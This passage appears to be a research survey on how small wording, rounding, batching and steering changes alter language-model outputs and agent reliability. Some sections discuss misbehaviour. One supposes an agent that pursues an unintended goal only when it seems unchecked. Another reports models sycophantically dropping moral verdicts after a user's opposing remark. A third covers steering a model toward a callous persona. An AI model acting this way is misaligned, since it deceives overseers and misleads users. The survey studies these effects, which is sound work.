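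The distances for the image classifier and the language models are hard to compare. Liu and Chu scaled every vector from the image classifier to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language models, because a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Some of the apparent spreading may therefore reflect hidden states getting longer in later layers.

The type of edit also mattered. In most of the models, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This is probably because a misspelt word breaks into different tokens. The paper's main text reports that rearranging a template has more effect than replacing one of its words, but an appendix reports the opposite.

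To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the other's. They call this steering, although it swaps a state instead of adding a fixed vector. Without a swap, the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed by an average of 2.49 between two versions of a prompt, a factor of 12 in probability. Swapping a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, swapping halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and swapping three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. All 11 models showed the same trend.

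So the effect of the wording passes through these hidden states. But copying part of one computation into another should make their results more alike, and because the swap removes every difference between the two states at once, it can't show that the distance matters more than the direction.

A high upper bound also doesn't show that the output changes much. The change reaches the bound only if the gradient and the difference between the hidden states point in the same direction. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would make the change about a fiftieth of the bound. The straight-line approximation may also fail over a distance as large as 70. Within each model family, models with higher bounds tended to be more sensitive to the template, but each family had only two or three members.

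*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compared the model's predictions instead of the distance between hidden states. It changed the names or number formats in school maths problems, for example writing "5 dollars" for "$5", and converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities. The predictions for the two versions diverged sharply across the layers in one problem where Mistral-7B's answer changed, and remained almost identical in another where the answer stayed the same. If hidden states usually drift apart even when the answer is stable, much of that drift must be in directions that hardly affect the prediction.

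### Interactions between words

A stable answer can still conceal changes inside the calculation. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. They calculated each contribution by masking words and seeing how the score changed. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the joint contribution is

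I(green, hand) = v(both words) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

where v is the log odds of the correct answer. This isolates the effect of the two words appearing together.

Qin and colleagues made small changes to templates, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and compared the important interactions before and after. When the model's answer changed, about half of the interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions either switched in this way or changed in size by more than a factor of two. The answer stayed the same because these changes partly cancelled out or were too small to affect which answer scored highest.

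All 50 open models tested scored above 1.2 on a 0-to-2 measure of this internal instability. Scores were lower for larger models, for models with instruction training and for prompts that included worked examples. They were higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These factors mainly affected interactions between a few words, while interactions among many words remained unstable.

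The last result may be partly due to how interactions are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four scores, and one between ten words combines 1,024. If each score had a small independent error, the typical error in the ten-word interaction would be 32 times that in a single score. The interactions for any function add up to its output by definition, so their perfect fit to the model's score doesn't prove that the model reasons in these units.

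Models with more stable interactions gave more consistent answers, which supports using the measure to compare models. This doesn't settle whether hidden instability on one question is a sign that its answer will change under some other rewording, which would be more useful to know for predicting behaviour.

### Are better prompts more stable?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for features of the request itself that go with stability. They took 12,000 instructions and had a model rewrite each one ten ways, giving 132,000 prompts. The model Qwen-plus answered them all, and another model, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues compared the mean score with the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the 11 scores varied. The best-fitting line was

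mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × SD

and it accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, meaning that requests a model handles well are also the ones it handles consistently.

Part of the relationship between the mean and the SD follows from how they are calculated. Eleven scores of 90 have a mean of 90 and an SD of 0. If one of them drops to 20, the mean falls to 84 and the SD rises to 20, so occasional failures both lower the mean and raise the SD. Scores also can't exceed 100, which limits the variation when the mean is high. The judge's instructions required different scores for even subtly different answers, which would create some variation by itself. Some rewrites also changed the meaning of the request, either by adding irrelevant background or by making it deliberately vague.

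An experiment by Xie and colleagues provides better evidence about what makes a prompt stable. A program rewrote prompts to use technical terms and explicit instructions, such as "step by step". The standard deviation of the scores fell in all six types of task. For coding, it fell from 13.0 to 7.7 while the mean score rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, it fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean dropped from 79 to 73. In one example, the program turned a request to sort a list into a request to use a particular sorting method. Much of the extra stability therefore probably comes from asking for something narrower, which helps only if that is what the user wanted.

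### How large is the effect?

Early studies reported very large effects from trivial changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts the best-known result, in which Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change Llama-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points. The median over 53 tasks was 6.4 points, so the famous figures are extremes, and they come from models that are now several generations old.

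Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to small input changes came from how the answers were marked. Many tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, or search its reply for an answer in a fixed format, instead of assessing the full answer. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form can therefore be marked wrong.

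Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions with 12 templates each. They always used greedy decoding. They marked the results first with the usual rules and then with an LLM judge that saw the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with an SD of 28 points. With the judge, the SD was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, but 12 values with that SD can't span more than about 2.5, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

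The table shows how closely the model rankings from different templates agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column comes from human markers, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set.

| Question set | Ranking agreement, rules | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
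| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare the rankings of four open models, and the last compares all seven. The marking rules for MATH already recognised equivalent expressions, and the judge made almost no difference there. Bad marking clearly caused much of the instability on the other sets.

The human markers' results still show a substantial effect. Across all six sets, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under every template, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, barely half did. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare average scores. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, all 12 would agree about 73% of the time. But the variation matters to someone relying on a single answer,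 because the verdict on more than a quarter of the questions depended on the template.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what to count. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under 11 of 12 wordings. The non-determinism rate, used by Faghih and colleagues, counts the question as unstable because the verdicts are not all the same. Their mismatch rate counts it only if the model failed on the original wording. PromptSensiScore, used by Liu and Chu, is the share of pairs of wordings with different verdicts, which is 11 out of 66, or 0.17. Adding wordings can raise the non-determinism rate but never lower it, so its values are not comparable between studies that used different numbers of wordings.

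Average accuracy misses even more of these changes. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for making harmless edits to test questions. On ARC-Challenge, swapping in easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers. The test compared the probabilities of the listed options, so if Hua and colleagues are right, some of these changes may not have appeared in written answers.

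Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how often the best wording depends on the question. If one template works only for the first of two questions and another works only for the second, both have an accuracy of 50%, and comparing these averages shows no sensitivity to wording. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, 54% of the gap between the best and worst template for individual questions arose because the best template differed between questions, so choosing a single best template could not have removed it.

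Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to listed answers can also hide its sensitivity to small input changes. Sadrieh points out that the right option only has to remain the most probable on the list, even if the model would write something else when answering freely. The wording of the options also affects the scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option by its most probable paraphrase and found that this narrowed the gaps between models' English and Spanish results, including for models with up to 120 billion parameters.

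A judge is also sensitive to small changes in its input, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this sensitivity rather than assume it is harmless. The risk seems small in Hua and colleagues' study, because two different judges gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge and human markers largely agreed with the main judge. Checking an answer against a known solution is also easier than choosing the better of two essays, where the Arena-Hard judge often changed its verdict.

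### Training models to ignore wording

An operator can reduce sensitivity by asking a question in several wordings and taking the majority answer, but must pay for every extra run. Training could make the model itself more consistent, most simply by including many wordings of each example in the training data. In Sadrieh's comparison, this method produced the highest accuracy in general but did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

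Sadrieh attributes this to interference between the wordings. Each wording produces its own proposed adjustments to the model's weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the adjustments shrank them by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the most total support for each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random.

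On the two smallest models, these methods roughly halved the variation between wordings, counting only questions that the model could answer in at least one wording. Accuracy fell somewhat in Llama-3.2-1B but was among the best in Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained those with LoRA, a less compute-intensive technique that adjusts a small set of added weights, and suspects that LoRA is the cause. Because size and training technique changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

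Older methods that penalise a model for responding differently to two wordings did poorly on new tasks because the consistency they taught did not carry over. Sadrieh also examined six questions that the model had answered especially inconsistently after ordinary training. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered each of four questions the same way under every template, but it got one question wrong under every template.

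### Recent frontier models

The strongest models are very stable on questions that they almost always get right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models from 2025 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with no special instructions and 98.6% with either an expert persona or a strict format. Any question it got right in one condition and wrong in another counts as an error in one of them. Adding the expert persona can therefore have changed whether its answer was right on at most 2.6% of questions, the sum of the two error rates.

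Accuracy provides no such limit when a question has no agreed answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both scenarios in at least nine pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rates of agreement could be around 20 percentage points lower.

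Open-ended writing seems more sensitive. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent a creature from another planet, and judges score how novel it is. Across six wordings of the request, average scores ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.20 to 5.40 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude scored highest of the three with the original wording but lowest when the prompt described the creature as having "evolved". That word may invite a different kind of creature, so the models could be responding sensibly. Each average for a new wording also comes from only ten responses, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

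The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from adding a remark to the conversation rather than rewording the question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral scenarios. They first asked each model for a verdict on each scenario 21 times to measure how evenly its answers were split. They then replayed a conversation containing the model's answer and added one line from the user, such as a fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion. They also replayed the conversation without that line to measure how often the verdict changed anyway.

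In the main group of ten models, the opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the original answers were divided than when all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten most divided scenarios and averaged 25.5 points across all scenarios. The margin formula predicts this pattern.

But the same remark changed 17.5% more of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts even on scenarios where all 21 answers had agreed. Such scenarios were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. The opinion did not move Claude Opus 5, even when its answers had been divided. A wide margin protects an answer only if the new text moves the logits by less than the margin, and an opposing opinion can apparently move them by more.

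How much the verdicts changed depended as much on the kind of remark as on the model. A confident opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion changed them by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed by 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Across the ten models, susceptibility to opinions had almost no correlation with susceptibility to challenges, so testing a model with only one kind of remark would be little help in predicting its response to the other.

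## How small differences grow or fade as a model writes and acts

Most tests of rewording measure its effect on one verdict or one short answer. A model that reasons for several pages generates thousands of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for every later token. Because of this feedback, a tiny difference between two runs can grow until the texts are unrelated, or it can fade without affecting the answer. For example, one run might begin "First, add the prices" and another "Let's add up the prices", and both can reach the same total.

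Suppose a model writes a long text twice, the two runs differ only in rounding, and at each token the rounding has a one in a thousand chance of changing the choice. The chance that the two texts are still identical is 90% after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. In real texts, the risk is concentrated at tokens where the model's top choices are almost equally likely.

### Differences that stay hidden until a token changes

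Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked how small differences grow or fade during ordinary text generation. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, with greedy decoding. They created pairs of runs by adding a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings, about as small as the rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic. In roughly 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and their hidden states sometimes moved closer together. Then one token differed, and the hidden states quickly jumped apart.

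Jaca and colleagues found that exponential growth fitted their data poorly, so they also counted the tokens written before the two outputs first differed. Greedy decoding would explain the jumps in the difference between runs, because both runs receive the same new token until their highest-scoring tokens differ. But the altered prompt stays in the context, and the model attends to it at every step.

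To test the role of attention, they limited the model to reading only the most recent tokens and varied how many. With a window of one token, the difference could not spread. With very small windows, the runs separated almost at once. With medium windows, the runs never separated during the test, because identical new tokens filled the window and the model could no longer read the altered prompt. With large windows that still included the prompt, the runs did separate, but later. So a difference can fade completely if the model can no longer read its source.

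These results come almost entirely from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the pattern across windows depends on the size of the initial change. The distances also don't measure how often the outcome changes, since two texts with different words can reach the same answer.

### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a theory of when the outcome gets settled. Suppose a model has written a story about a cat. If you delete the last sentence and let the model write a new ending, the result will almost certainly still be a cat story. But if you delete everything from the first mention of the cat onwards, the new version may be about a dog. When the share of cat stories falls sharply as you delete a few more tokens, those tokens form a critical window.

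The theory treats the model's possible outputs as a mixture of types, each with its own probability and its own distribution of texts. Let A be one group of types, such as cat stories, inside a larger group B, such as all pet stories. The theory measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Now delete the last t tokens, and suppose that two things are true of what remains:

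- The beginnings of A texts and B texts differ by at most ε, so almost nothing shows that the pet is a cat.
- The beginnings of B texts and all other texts differ by at least 1 − ε², so it is still clear that the story is about a pet.

If the model now rewrites the ending of an A text, the distribution of results differs from the normal mix of B texts by at most

ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the total probability of the types outside B divided by that of the types inside it. If ε is 0.05 and pet stories make up half of the model's output, the limit is 0.085. In other words, rewriting a cat story from that point gives nearly the usual mix of cats, dogs and other pets. The critical window runs from there to the point where the text has become recognisably a cat story.

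The theorem's assumptions are mild. The types can be anything, including "right answer" and "wrong answer", and the proof works for any model that builds its output by gradually adding information. But the theorem doesn't show that a narrow window exists, which requires further assumptions. The two conditions may never hold at the same time, in which case the theorem gives no useful result. One of the paper's examples models solving a maths problem as a random walk that steps in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak one. The length of the window is then proportional to 1/Δ², however long the solution is, so doubling Δ shortens the window to a quarter of its length.

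Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship" and four similar sentences. After "The", both options are possible, and the next token determines which one the model writes. When the researchers cut the output at different points and generated new endings, the probability of getting the same answers again rose sharply exactly where the theory predicted. This is more an illustration than a hard test, because the format leaves only one place where each choice can happen.

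They also looked for critical windows in ordinary reasoning, using 400 questions from each of seven sets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They cut each response at a series of points, generated 100 new endings from each point, and recorded a window if the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one point to the next. On the MATH set, windows appeared in 42% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5. Responses with windows were less accurate in every combination of model and question set, by between 3 and 73 percentage points.

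That does not show that critical windows cause mistakes. A probability can rise by more than 0.5 only if it starts below 0.5, so a question that a model almost always answers the same way cannot have a window. Windows therefore occur on questions where the model was undecided, which are probably harder anyway.

The method works backwards from a finished text, but an operator could use the same idea while a model is still writing. The operator would pause the model, sample twenty continuations and check whether they already agree. This is an ensemble forecast for the rest of the text, and repeating it every few tokens would take a lot of compute.

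An early mistake also matters less if the model can recover from it. Li and colleagues argue that training on examples of corrections helps because these texts start as one type and end as another, so the opening words determine less of what follows.

### A model fed its own averaged output

Choosing a token discards small differences in the scores. Some recent methods, including Soft Thinking, keep those differences by skipping the choice and feeding the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies this kind of feedback in a loop where a fixed prompt is followed by a single slot. The slot holds an average, the model calculates new probabilities from the prompt and the slot, and the resulting average replaces the old one.

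This is not ordinary text generation. The context never grows, the model cannot read its earlier outputs, and the state can change by any amount, however small. These simplifications let Jones calculate exactly how a small change develops. If x is the vector in the slot and eₜ is the embedding of token t, the next vector is

F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

where pₜ(x) is the softmax probability at temperature T. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of F is the product of three factors:

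DF(x) = (1/T) × Cov(e) × J(x)

J is the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to x. Cov(e) is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. It is large when the probability is spread across several tokens with very different embeddings, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it.

If there are only two tokens, with embeddings a distance d apart, the product of the first two factors is p(1 − p)d²/T. This is d² times the slope of the margin curve from the single-token case. The table shows the product for d = 1.

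| Margin between the two tokens | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Low temperatures suppress small differences except near a tie, and high temperatures suppress them everywhere. Jones proved that above some temperature the loop always ends in the same state, wherever it starts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the proof requires a temperature of at least about 2,700, but the highest temperature at which Jones found chaos without steering was about 1.9. The proven threshold is therefore valid but far too high to show where chaos actually stops. In four long sweeps, chaos appeared between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9, with stable stretches within that range.

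Jones classed a loop as chaotic if it had a positive Lyapunov exponent and did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. Changing the temperature or steering the model moved the loop between repetition and chaos. One setting of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced "is it is it" without end, and another alternated irregularly between paragraphs of "The question" and "The existence". Even with identical settings, the starting vector could determine which pattern the loop fell into. Chaos also occurred in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, across a fifth of one range of steered settings.

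It is hard to tell in advance which settings will be chaotic. Jones mapped the same range of temperatures and steering strengths for 19 prompts, and between 6% and 15% of the settings were chaotic for each. But the chaotic settings for the original prompt overlapped with those for the other prompts by only 1% to 37%. Running the loop and measuring it worked much better, as derivatives from about twenty steps gave the right sign for the long-run Lyapunov exponent in 23 of 24 cases. These derivatives had to be multiplied together, because the largest possible stretching in any single step was above 1 on average in both stable and chaotic loops.

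### Batch effects

Rounding errors also changed the text far more often in chaotic loops than in periodic ones. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped the requests into batches. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the batch layout stayed the same, each pair of runs matched exactly.

This contrast appears only with very precise arithmetic. In a 16-bit format that language models commonly use, almost all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. A stable regime protects against errors only up to a certain size, and ordinary rounding errors can be larger.

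Jones then tested answers during which the context grows as the model writes. Two Qwen2.5 models used a short version of Soft Thinking to solve each of 96 two-digit additions twice, once alone and once in a batch with three others. At one temperature for each model, batching changed 56% of the answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 7-billion-parameter one. At a higher temperature, batching changed no answers, and the smaller model solved 90 of the sums while the larger solved all 96. The procedure worked badly at the lower temperature, since the smaller model got only 23 sums right when it ran alone.

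A further test with 128 sums provides the best evidence that feedback was responsible. Before each step, Jones replaced the model's stored calculations with those from a reference run, so that rounding differences could not build up. The share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8% in the smaller model and from 41% to zero in the larger one.

On 256 school maths problems, changing the batch size altered 21% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers under Soft Thinking, but 2.3% when it reasoned in ordinary text with greedy decoding. The model solved at most 30% of the problems with Soft Thinking and 89% with ordinary text. The difference in stability may have causes other than continuous feedback, because changing the batch size still altered 17.6% of answers when the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token.

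Three models trained to reason at length also changed between 10% and 29% of their answers, whether they used averaged or ordinary sampled tokens. Nearly all of these changes came on problems where at least one run hit a length limit. When both runs finished within the limit, the batch changed 3 of 480 answers with averaged tokens and none of 477 with sampled ones. It seems that many differences in wording don't affect the answer when a model completes its reasoning. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because one of the models still changed 17% of its sampled answers in a later test with a limit more than twice as long.

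Chaotic loops were a poor predictor of errors in ordinary answers. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems and compared the prompts whose loops were chaotic with the rest. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower for the chaotic group, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for difficulty. The spread of probabilities for the first token, which is far easier to measure than a Lyapunov exponent, accounted for nearly all of the gap.

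### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

When attempts at the same task end differently, one can ask how much of the total error is inconsistency and how much is the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the target, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

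If an agent completes a task (scored 1) with probability p and otherwise fails (scored 0), its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table shows these values for three agents, averaged over each agent's tasks.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of its tasks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
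| Fails each task one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Fails each task half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last two rows show that the name "error-incoherence" can be misleading. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every task becomes more consistent, and its variance falls by almost two-thirds. Its error-incoherence still rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because its bias falls even more.

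Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes to AI risk. For the software repairs, they applied the squared error above to each test that the repaired code had to pass. For multiple choice, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, using a related formula based on logarithms.

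Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the rise, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer one.

Even so, length may be a symptom of incoherent errors rather than their cause. An attempt can run long because it has already gone wrong, and a long argument may make more of the wrong options look defensible. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4, whereas we would expect it to rise if length itself caused the incoherence. An unusually long attempt could still be a useful warning sign, because an operator can see its length before knowing whether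 the answer is right.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so total error shrank but a larger share of it came from inconsistency.

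### Whether inconsistency shows the absence of a goal

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) likewise contrasts "incoherence" with "systematic misalignment".

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, objects that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias would score as almost totally incoherent even though it hardly ever fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the paper's summary gives too much weight to the cases where larger models scored as more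 incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The link between length and error-incoherence is less controversial. Even according to the post, the paper could have reported it as a straightforward finding.

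It is harder to tell what variation between attempts reveals about an agent's goals. Suppose an agent fails each task one time in ten. The failures may be random slips, or the agent may pursue an unwanted goal whenever something suggests that nobody is checking, which happens in one attempt in ten. Its error-incoherence is 0.9 in both cases, because the score is based only on whether each attempt succeeded. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to check whether the failures share a trigger or benefit the same party.

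A model with a hidden goal that led to the same unwanted result every time would show high bias, so low bias makes that kind of goal less likely on the tasks tested. But those tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that bias would come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about a capable model with a badly chosen training objective.

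### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents add a second kind of feedback, because their actions change files, accounts and messages that they later read. Rabanser and colleagues tested their 15 models on GAIA, a set of general tasks such as web research, and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. The study used only one software framework to run the agents on each set of tasks, and the results might differ with another.

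Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents using a fixed interface to call tools varied less in the sequence of tools they called than in the details they passed to those tools. On a scale where higher means more consistent, the sequence averaged 0.87 and the details averaged 0.69. Agents were right 90% of the time in the conditions with the most consistent sequences and 61% in those with the least, but variation in the details had no clear relationship with success. An operator could therefore run a new task several times and treat differences in the sequence as a warning that the results may be wrong, although easy tasks may simply produce both stable sequences and correct results.

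Newer models can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at finding the causes of faults, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from 32 to 36% with Luna to 7 or 8% with Sol. Most of the stronger model's advantage in this test was reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found a different pattern, so size or capability alone doesn't determine how consistent an agent will be.

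An average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would be just 2%, and if each task always had the same outcome, it would still be 61%. The actual figure falls between the two because some tasks nearly always succeed while others vary. In the paper's own 23,392 runs, reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became more complex.

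*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar split for an agent using a Claude Sonnet model. The agent attempted 87 tasks five times each, and succeeded at least once on 24 but every time on only 12. Most tasks hardly varied between runs, so the inconsistency was concentrated in a minority. The measured size of that minority was unreliable, since 25% of tasks gave varying scores in one round of tests, but 46% did in a separate round with the same configuration on 50 of those tasks.

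### What retries, averaging and checks can repair

How much another attempt helps depends on the chance of success on each task and on whether there is a way to recognise a good result. The table assumes five independent attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | All five succeed | Most succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
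| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote helps when the right answer is the most common one, but does harm when a wrong answer is more common. The last column is relevant only if a reliable test, such as a good set of software tests, can identify the successful result. Without one, an operator with one good result and four bad ones doesn't know which to keep.

Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, but the bias stayed the same.

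Repeated attempts are also hard to use once an agent acts on the world. A company can compare five drafts of a refund decision, but only before it sends the money. An agent can make repeated attempts in a copy of the system if the copy behaves like the original.

Checks during a task can stop an error before later steps build on it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result. The agent will finish correctly 37% of the time. If a check after each step finds and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, the figure rises to 90%. This calculation assumes that the check fails independently of the agent. If the checker is a second copy of the same model, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes that the agent makes, and the gain will be smaller.

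None of this helps much with tasks that an agent cannot do. In the tests with Claude Sonnet, the average success rate on a single run was 19%. Five attempts per task and a perfect check would have raised it to 28%, because the agent failed 63 of the 87 tasks every time.

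## Sharp changes in behaviour as examples, temperature or steering increase

A model's behaviour may hardly respond to gradual changes in an input or setting, then change almost completely over a narrow range. This can happen as a user adds examples to a prompt one by one, or as an operator raises the temperature or the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states. A test that stops below the narrow range can easily miss the behaviour above it.

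### Why steady evidence can have a sudden effect

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for this pattern. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about which statements it would make, and training has made it very unlikely to answer as a callous persona would. If p is the probability that an answer matches the persona, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals 0 when p is 0.5 and −6 when p is about 0.0025.

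Let c be the hypothesis that the text calls for the persona and c′ the hypothesis that it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the log odds after a prompt x:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the log prior odds, b, which reflect the model's training. The second is the evidence from the examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. Earlier experiments found that each additional example adds less evidence, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The sum over N examples is roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α), so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

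Steering enters through the assumption that the model represents the persona as a direction in its hidden states. Moving a hidden state m units in that direction then adds am to the log odds, whatever the prompt. The full formula is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

and p is σ(log odds), where σ is the S-shaped function that turned a margin into a probability for a single token. For a choice between "yes" and "no" at T = 1, the log odds are the margin between the two tokens' logits.

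The table uses invented values, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log odds without steering are −6 + √N.

| Examples | Log odds without steering | p without steering | p with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

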